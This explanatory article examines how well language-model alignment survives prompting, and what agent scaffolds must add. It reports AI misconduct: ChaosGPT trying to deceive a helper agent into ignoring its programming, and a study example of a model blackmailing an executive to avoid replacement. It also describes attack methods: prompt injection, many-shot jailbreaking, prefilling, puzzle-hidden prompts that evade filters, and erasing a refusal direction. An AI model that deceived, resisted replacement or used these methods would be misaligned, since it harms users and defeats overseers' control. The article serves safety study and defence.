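# How well a language model's alignment training holds up under prompting, and what an agent built on it needs besides

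## What alignment training does to a model, and what is later built around it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers train each model in stages, and in the later stages they try to get it to answer helpfully and to refuse requests when complying would do serious harm. Model-level alignment is the good behaviour that training has put into a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes.

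Other people then use the finished model for their own purposes. They write standing instructions for it, connect it to mailboxes and payment systems, and let it act over many steps. Anyone responsible for the outcome has to work out whether the trained behaviour holds up under these conditions and, where it might not, what the rest of the system has to supply.

### How developers make a model

A language model starts as a network whose weights are random numbers. In pretraining, developers feed it enormous collections of text and adjust the weights to improve its prediction of each next piece of text. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result, called a base model, holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to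 use because it treats an instruction as text to complete, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a request for a packing list for Norway, it may continue the request as if it were the start of a forum post, adding a few lines about when the traveller is leaving.

Choosing the pretraining text is a developer's earliest chance to influence a model's behaviour. Developers mostly curate this text by removing material. They filter out harmful content and duplicates, and can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Some curation adds material instead. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described on its Alignment Science Blog how it trained on documents about Claude's written principles and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A language model wrote both in the style of ordinary pretraining text.

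The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on requests paired with good answers. The model begins to answer requests instead of only continuing the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes this as learning to produce answers in the right shape.

Two well-formed answers can still differ a lot in how useful or harmful they are, and preference training addresses that difference. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which outputs only a score predicting how people would judge an answer. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's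 weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A variant that needs less computation, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, has the model criticise and revise its own answers using a written set of principles, so that training does not rely on human feedback alone, as Fortune (2026) reported. People are still involved. In the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, published in June 2026, Anthropic lists preference selection among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

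Reinforcement learning of any kind, which *What Broke & Why* calls "a sculptor, not a source", makes some of a model's attempts more likely and others less. It has nothing to work with where the model makes no attempt at all. A behaviour that training has made rare may still be there, which matters for safety. For many of its chemical and biological risk tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the harmlessness safeguards. It expected that version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the final model, but did not compare the two directly. If the expectation is right, harmlessness training mainly changes whether the model uses what it knows, whereas removing text before pretraining aims to keep the model from learning it.

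Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has also become important for training agents. It scores the model by checking the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work and go straight from an instruction-following model to this stage. The score rewards finishing the task, but unless the developer adds other checks, it does not reflect whether the model read files it should not have.

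### After training, text does the steering

After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) states that from then on its behaviour "can only be affected via prompting". Anyone who holds the weights is an exception, because they can train the model further or intervene in its internal computations, but everyone else can influence it only through text. Even a chatbot that seems to remember last week's conversation usually does so because software has put the old text, or a summary of it, back into the prompt.

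That text comes from several places. It normally starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's messages. According to an article in Lawfare, the system prompt generally sets the tone and spells out the purposes the model should and should not serve. The user's messages come next. Software may add documents it has looked up, and if the model can use tools, the software also adds their results.

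All of this reaches the model as one long sequence, so the model needs a way to rank the parts, which developers try to train in. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command under which the model obeys users and developers except in certain categories of harmful request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document of principles that Anthropic trains Claude on, uses "principals" for those whose instructions should carry weight: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users, but not the author of an email that the model happens to read.

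The model learns these rankings in training, as it does its other behaviour. No mechanism in the network forces the system prompt to prevail over a sentence in a web page, so the model will sometimes follow the web page instead.

### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model prompts, memory and tools, and carries out its tool calls. Suppose a firm runs an assistant that reads email and books travel, and an employee asks it to book a train to the Leeds meeting that a colleague has emailed about.

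1. The scaffold assembles a text from the firm's system prompt, a description of the available tools (mail search, a timetable, a booking service) and the employee's request. It sends this text to the model.
2. The model returns more text. In place of an answer, this is a call, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for "Leeds".
3. The scaffold reads the call, applies whatever checks the firm has written, and runs the search with the employee's login. It adds the colleague's email to the text and sends the whole thing back to the model.
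4. With the date and time now in the text, the model returns a call to the timetable. After another round it returns a call to book the 8.15.
5. The scaffold makes the booking, or first pauses to ask the employee. It adds the confirmation to the text, the model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The model only returns text, and ordinary software searches the mailbox, logs in and pays. The agent layer is everything outside the weights that shapes what the assistant does: the goal, the choice of tools, the login's permissions, the pause before payment and any later review of the log. The firm can change all of it without changing the model. For example, it might let the mail tool read mail but not send it. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs.

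The system prompt belongs to the agent layer because the firm writes it, but it affects what the agent does only through the model. A £200 spending limit in the system prompt therefore holds only as long as the model follows it, while a booking service that rejects payments above £200 enforces the limit whatever the model writes.

Commercial products already treat the model and what is built around it as separable. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run on any Claude model the user picks, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with added safety classifiers, separate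 AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. A good test result for a model therefore does not establish how the product will perform. OpenAI likewise says that its Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product".

### How the trained behaviour can fail

Users sometimes attack a model themselves with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model or its safeguards to allow what they should refuse. In 2023 Wolf and colleagues described a common form in which users had the model play a malicious character. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attacks of this general type have since become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

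The operator's wrapper can cause harm even when nobody is attacking the system. An operator is entitled to give the model a role and a goal, but the goal may conflict with behaviour that looked reliable in chat. If the travel firm tells its assistant to cut costs above all else and gives it access to everybody's bookings, the assistant may cancel colleagues' seats. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies a more severe conflict, in which a model must either do something harmful to preserve its assigned goal or refuse and lose it. In one example, a model blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced. The paper also shows how giving the model tools, or only a partial view of its situation, changes how often it takes the harmful action. A rate measured in plain chat may therefore not apply to the same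 model inside a scaffold.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The user and operator may both be honest. The message about Leeds, for example, might come from a stranger and contain an instruction to forward the employee's passport scan. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited help here, because the employee could properly have asked for the same thing, and only the source of the instruction makes it wrong.

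Further training differs from all of these because it changes the weights. A firm might unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the firm's booking records. Somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights are published, might train it specifically to remove its refusals. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove. In either case, the developer's published safety results were measured on different weights from the ones now in use.

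In each of these failures, something undid good behaviour that the model already had, but a model can also be badly aligned from the start. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. Askell and Carlsmith likewise acknowledge that Claude may have picked up mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without being aware of it.

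These cases can look identical from the outside. An assistant that sends a passport scan to a stranger may have obeyed an injected instruction, a careless system prompt or a bad habit from training. Rerunning the task with one change at a time can help tell these apart, for example by removing the suspicious email, replacing the firm's system prompt with a plain one, and restoring the developer's original weights. If the assistant still misbehaves after all these changes, the original training is the likely cause. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since no training covers every situation, and a failure in a setting that nobody trained for could reasonably count on either side. The distinction still matters for choosing a fix, because better resistance to hostile prompts will not repair a model that learned the wrong thing. A mail tool that cannot send would protect the passport scan in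 all of these cases.

### ChaosGPT

An episode from April 2023 shows why the two questions need separate answers. Auto-GPT was a new open-source scaffold that let a chat model break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them. An anonymous user modified it, named the result ChaosGPT, and assigned it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" whose goals included destroying humanity. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's standard paid interface and could browse the web, save files, execute code and consult other GPT agents. The user switched on "continuous mode", which keeps the loop running until the task is complete. On-screen text advised against that setting as "potentially dangerous", according to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023).

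ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device. It then recruited a helper agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to do more research. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching by itself. At the time of the article, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

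This was a YouTube stunt, not a controlled test. Still, if The Decoder was right about the model, the same trained model refused to help under one prompt and planned mass destruction under another. The refusal did not change the outcome, because nothing in the scaffold stopped the agent when the model refused. Safeguards in the training and the scaffold had little to do with the harmless ending. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* observed that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, but warned that once somebody builds an AI capable of severe harm, it takes only one person to ask it to cause that harm. Agents have since improved in both respects. Those described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* develop software and make purchases online with far less human help.

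## What can be proved about undoing alignment with a prompt

Preference training makes harmful answers rarer. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, to help determine whether it can make them so rare that no prompt brings them back. They proved that if a model meets certain conditions, some prompt will undo its alignment, and that making the bad behaviour rarer lengthens that prompt only slightly. Checking whether real models meet these conditions is harder than proving the result.

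### Splitting a model into two parts

For a given behaviour, such as politeness, the framework uses a function B that assigns every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average of B over the sentences it might produce next, weighted by their probabilities. A prompt changes those probabilities and therefore the score. A well-aligned model scores close to +1 without a prompt.

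The next step is to write the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of two others:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part and P₊ a well-behaved one. The weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt, and alignment training reduces it. We can picture the parts as different sources of training text, such as abusive forums for P₋ and considerate writing for P₊.

Two more numbers describe the parts. The first, γ, is negative, and the ill-behaved part, P₋, scores γ or worse on average whatever the prompt. The second, β, measures how well the parts can be told apart from each sentence. For sentences that P₋ produces, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability under P₋ to their probability under P₊ must average more than β, however much text from P₋ has come before. With β = 10, a typical ill-behaved sentence is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times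 as probable under P₋ as under P₊.

### Why a few sentences are enough

The proof treats a prompt as evidence about which part the text is coming from. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

This result follows from the rules of probability for any mixture, whether or not the network carries out the calculation. Each sentence typical of P₋ that an attacker feeds in multiplies the odds of ill-behaved text by about e^β. Suppose log 1/α is 20, which makes α about two in a billion, and β is 10. After one sentence the odds of ill-behaved text are 1 to 22,000. After two they are even, and after three they are 22,000 to 1 in favour.

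Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. For any margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With ε = 0.1, the example gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences. If training made α a million times smaller, the sum in the brackets would rise by only 13.8, and the length would rise to about 3.8 sentences. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α because the attacker gains exponentially with each sentence.

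Generating n answers and releasing the best one does not increase the required prompt length much. A bad answer is then released only if all n are bad, which adds log n inside the brackets. With 1,000 answers, the length rises from 2.4 sentences to about 3.1.

A system prompt that tells the model to behave well gives more protection. Each of its sentences is evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh all of them, so the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. With the ratios that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one model, a ten-sentence system prompt adds about 20 sentences to the attack. A model's own refusals have the same effect, since each one stays in the conversation as evidence for P₊. In both cases, a long enough attack prompt still exists.

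### The experiment on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated them with two models. For P₊ they used Llama 2 13B chat, a preference-trained model from Meta. For P₋ they used a copy of it fine-tuned on statements from the bad end of a behaviour called agreeableness. Comparing the two gave a β of about 20.

In a second test, a badly behaved copy of the chat model wrote prompts, which were fed to the original model one sentence at a time. The original's answers were then sorted by hand. After one sentence, all the answers were good, but the model increasingly gave bad ones as the prompts grew. The change came at about three sentences, roughly the length the fitted curve predicted. Llama's default aligning system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

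This is decent evidence for the mechanism and weaker evidence for the numbers. To estimate β, the team used a prompt format that the chat model could withstand, because that model had to stand in for the well-behaved part. The prompts that broke its alignment used a different format, which included the marks that separate turns in a chat, so the β of 20 was not estimated under the conditions in which the model gave way. The team also judged each answer by its first sentence, which doesn't show that the model would write pages of competent help with something dangerous.

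The same measurements on the base version of Llama 2, before any preference training, gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that preference training lowers α but raises β, making bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. By their formula, this could shorten the prompt guaranteed to produce bad behaviour. If training raised log 1/α from 5 to 20 and β from 2 to 10, for example, the guaranteed length would fall from 4.4 sentences to 2.4. But the base model was already giving bad answers after one sentence, when the chat model was giving none. The formula gives only an upper limit on the length needed, so the model with the lower limit may not be the one that needs the shorter prompt, and the conjecture remains open.

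### Which models the theorem covers

Any distribution can be split into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved one, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that a single ill-behaved part, with a fixed weight α, stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the other part over text of any length. One could test this assumption. Because P is never smaller than α P₋, the model must give ill-behaved text at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the ill-behaved part gives it, however long the text runs. A model that reliably recovers its good behaviour after a page of bad text violates the assumption, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

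To support the assumption, Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of two Llama models. Across 100 behaviours, the classifiers separated good statements from bad ones with an average accuracy of about 95%. The models clearly represent the difference, but their output need not be a sum of two fixed distributions. Wolf and colleagues needed an approximation to get from the first claim to the second.

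The theorem does not apply if α is zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that common alignment methods cannot reach zero, because they only reweight outputs. Multiplying a positive probability by a positive number never gives zero, so the aligned model can still produce anything the base model could. This is right about individual answers, but Wolf's condition also requires an ill-behaved part of the model whose weight does not shrink to zero as the text gets longer. A model can give every bad sentence some tiny probability without having such a part.

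At best, an attacker can make the model behave like P₋, which is limited to what the model has learned. If the model never learned how to make a nerve agent, the right prompt may produce a compliant answer that is wrong. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data therefore limits the model's competence, which the theorem does not address.

The theorem also describes a model with no separate safeguards. The prompts in the proof consist of openly ill-behaved text, which a filter might easily spot and block. Best-of-n sampling is a little like a filter, but it must release one of its n answers even when all of them are bad.

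Later papers have tried to prove limits without the mixture. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) considers a model that must meet one exact requirement on harmful inputs and a different one on benign inputs. Its proof assumes that the functions are analytic, meaning so smooth that their values on any small region determine them everywhere connected to it. Meeting the first requirement exactly on harmful inputs then forces the model to meet it on benign inputs too, which contradicts the second. The proof depends on the requirements being exact, since a smooth function can come extremely close to two different targets in two different places. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no guardrail can robustly enforce a policy against adversarial prompts. This kind of argument applies to guarantees covering every possible prompt.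 It doesn't estimate how long a successful prompt must be or how hard it is to find, and Wolf's formula is more useful on that point.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

The clearest evidence on prompt length comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). Over the previous year, the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had grown from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to as many as 10 million. The attack in the paper uses this extra room by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then ending with the attacker's real request.

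On Claude 2.0, five examples did nothing and 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give malevolent answers on a personality test. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the rates are history, but the shape of the curve is still interesting. Anil and colleagues measured the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely, and found that it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

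C × n^(−a) + K

For example, if K is zero and a is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the quantity. If it falls from 4 to 2, the probability of that answer rises from about 2% to about 14%.

Ordinary learning from examples in a prompt, on tasks unrelated to safety, followed the same kind of law. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also needed fewer examples, probably because they are better at this sort of learning. If undoing alignment with examples relies on the same mechanism as ordinary learning, a developer cannot remove that mechanism without making the model worse at picking up legitimate tasks.

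The results fit Wolf's general claim that more hostile text has more effect, but they fit the simple formula less well. Under the formula, once a prompt passes the critical length, the remaining gap between the model and P₋ closes exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. With Wolf's parameter values, five examples would already be more than enough. The results don't refute the theorem, which guarantees only that some short prompt exists, not that the prompt an attacker writes will work. But they do suggest against treating "2.4 sentences" as a forecast for a real model.

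Standard alignment training, whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not reduce the exponent a. In the illustration above, if training doubles C, the attacker needs four times as many examples to make a harmful answer as likely as before. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model specifically to refuse such prompts also only delayed the harmful answers.

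A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result on Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant recovering and answering properly. They also tested stripping out the formatting marks that attackers use to make invented exchanges look real. Each measure flattened the curve, and the two worked best together. At 48 examples, about the most that reliably fitted in the context they used, fine-tuning essentially eliminated successful attacks. The model kept its ability to learn from examples and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

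This matters for the theory because the mixture condition rules out recovery after a long run of bad text. But on one of the four test sets, the curve still sloped in the attacker's favor after fine-tuning, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that attacks would begin to work again at around 256 examples. That is far more than 48, and would need a prompt about four times longer than the model could take. A cap on prompt length would prevent such attacks, but it would also restrict everyone with long documents to process.

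Anthropic had more success with software that classified and modified prompts before the model received them. In one case, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

### What filters cannot do

A filter of this kind can block a prompt that the model would have followed, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such filters have limits too. The filter in their main theorem either blocks each prompt or passes it on. It may learn from data and from querying the model, but it has no access to the weights and runs much faster than the model. It must also let most harmless prompts through.

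Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers designed for sending messages "to the future". Solving one means squaring a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n each time. As far as anyone knows, there is no shortcut without the prime factors of n, which the puzzle's maker knows. For example, with n = 35 and t = 10, a solver starts from 2 and squares ten times. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with 16 and get the same answer in four squarings. With a realistically large n and a huge t, the maker can compute the answer almost at once, while the solver needs a long time.

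Ball and colleagues hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle, then use the puzzle, which looks random, in place of the random choices a text generator makes when it picks words. The resulting prompt looks innocent. They define a model that recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and acts on the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one, because doing so would let it tell the puzzle from random digits, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

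The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exists a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, that defeats every filter much faster than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as covering any filter-based system, but the theorem guarantees only that at least one such model exists. The proof uses a model built to solve hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be "contrived". They reply that an outside filter with no view of the weights ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real ones, as when a flaw once thought theoretical let thieves steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This reply works against anyone who promises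 a universal filter, but it does not establish that a particular commercial model has the weakness.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the same paper. They ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two open filters. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts as written, and between 66% and 88% when they were encoded in ways that a capable model could decode. ShieldGemma let through 79% as written, and encoding made less difference. Getting past a filter is only half of a successful attack, and both filters were small. Still, the results show that the gap in computing power that the theorem depends on exists in actual software.

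The 2026 version also covers filters that check a model's answers. Such a filter can fail even if it is more powerful than the model, when the harm becomes apparent only through a longer computation than the filter can perform or through events in the world. One example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. According to the paper, an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise from the text.

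They conclude that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's, along with access to its internals. The theorem does not fully support this. It usually requires a gap in running time as large as that between t and t^c for some c below 1. This gap is enormous for large t, so the result may not cover a filter with half the model's computing power, or perhaps a tenth. The theorem also does not show that an equally powerful filter would succeed.

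Dutt and colleagues looked for the same limit empirically by allowing filters around several current models more and more queries. The rate of harmful outputs fell, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful outputs by keyword, so some of the remaining ones may have been harmless text that contained those keywords.

All these results concern software that has to recognise harmful text. They do not cover a fixed limit such as the booking service's £200 cap, which can be enforced without doing so.

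## Choosing how to train good behaviour in, and how deep it goes

Developers can try to make a model unwilling to give dangerous help, or try to keep it from learning how. In the position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) call the first approach suppressing a capability and the second removing it. They warn that filtering training data removes a capability only if the filter catches nearly all the documents that teach it.

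Removing knowledge from a model also works better for some problems than others. A model needs no special knowledge to flatter a user or resist being shut down, so a developer who wants to prevent these behaviours has to reduce the model's willingness.

### Why refusal training gives way

In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues gave two general explanations for jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, which occurs because pretraining teaches a model to handle far more kinds of text than its safety training covers. The model may refuse a request in plain English but comply when the same request is written in a code it learned to read in pretraining but never saw in safety training.

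*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the weakness in safety alignment to the opening of the answer. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models of the time. Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 97% with "I am unable".

The researchers then tested the base versions of these models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions and the Gemma one to 85%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2% and 1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore get good results by changing only the first few words of an answer.

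To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ P(w) log (P(w)/Q(w))

The sum runs over every possible next token w. P is the chat model's probability for that token and Q is the base model's. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero. Suppose the chat model starts with a refusal word 99% of the time and the base model does so 5% of the time. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, D is about 2.9. Now suppose that twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model gives the most likely next word a probability of 60% and the base model gives it 55%. D is then only about 0.005. In the real models, the divergence was also much larger in the first few tokens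 than later on.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the sample answers, and nobody naturally writes one that starts explaining how to break into a house and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to act on.

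Prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer, bypasses the opening that training changed. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Other attacks change the opening indirectly, either by searching automatically for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely or by sampling many answers until one opens differently. In Wolf's mixture, a harmful opening is strong evidence for the ill-behaved part.

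Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026 to compete with the leading closed ones, still has this weakness. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, with requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but when they supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, its highest rate of harmful help was 99.4%. The technique worked in every threat domain they tested.

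Testing the model only with direct requests would have made its refusals look almost perfect. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls all the text it receives, including the start of its answer. A company that hosts a model can prevent users from supplying the start of an answer, but they can still try indirect methods.

### Where refusal sits in the network

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in this space by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful instructions and the average for harmless ones.

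The researchers then erased that direction from the chat models' activations as they ran, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. The researchers concluded that, in each model they studied, one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Users of a hosted chatbot cannot edit its activations, but the finding still helps explain what a prompt can do. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some successful jailbreaks, the model's activations still represent the request as harmful, but the model does not refuse. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal might therefore catch harmful requests that the model answers.

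Other researchers doubt that there is only one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, the model's lack of an ability, or an unclear request. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were closest together. Erasing a direction also left several other components of refusal in place. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Developers who increase refusal this way should therefore expect more complaints from honest users, whichever direction they choose.

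*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) looked for refusal in the weights instead of the activations. The researchers used two pairs of small open models, each pairing a safety-trained model with a matching one that lacked that training, and copied parts of the safety-trained model into its partner. A language model's layers contain attention weights, which move information between tokens, and MLP weights, which process it at each token separately. The researchers tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, using 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

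In the first pair, copying the MLP weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals on the three benchmarks, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. Copying the MLP weights also worked better in the second pair. When the researchers copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, always choosing the block that helped most, they picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. In five of the six, adding more safety-trained blocks reduced refusals at some point.

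Both pairs of models are small, with roughly 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models may not have the same layout. The experiment also gives a rough idea of the side effects of refusal training. The researchers searched one benchmark for harmless prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. They found the 30 they wanted for the first pair, but only five for the second. Copying the first safety-trained model's MLP weights into its partner restored 11 of those 30 mistaken refusals, while copying its attention weights restored none, so in that model the weights that produced useful refusals also produced mistaken ones.

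### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

If a few words can switch refusal off, a developer may prefer a model with little dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining. Their filter first searched each document for terms from a keyword list, which took little computing, and more than 90% of documents passed. In the two-stage version, a small language model trained on labelled examples then classified the rest to select which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

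The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

The usual test, WMDP-Bio, asks multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline. Hostile prompts recovered little of the missing knowledge, especially on that version.

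Filtering held up best against further training. The researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the models still resisted learning the material. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

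O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those are relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

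A filter cannot stop someone from putting the missing knowledge into the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool is in much the same position, because it can retrieve such passages. Circuit breaking did block the use of supplied passages, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. However, no combination held up against an attacker who used both further training and supplied passages.

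The researchers reply that if dangerous information is easy to find, the model would add little, because a person could search for it without the model. This is reasonable for a single fact but less reassuring for an agent that can collect scattered facts and work out how they fit together, an ability their multiple-choice questions did not test. A company that hosts its model could also use this limit by giving a database of sensitive biology only to trusted users.

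Filtering has worked much less well for attitudes than for facts. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes left models less robust to hostile prompts. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find. They did not train their models to chat, so the experiment does not show how filtering and refusal training work together in a finished product.

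According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot similarly tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

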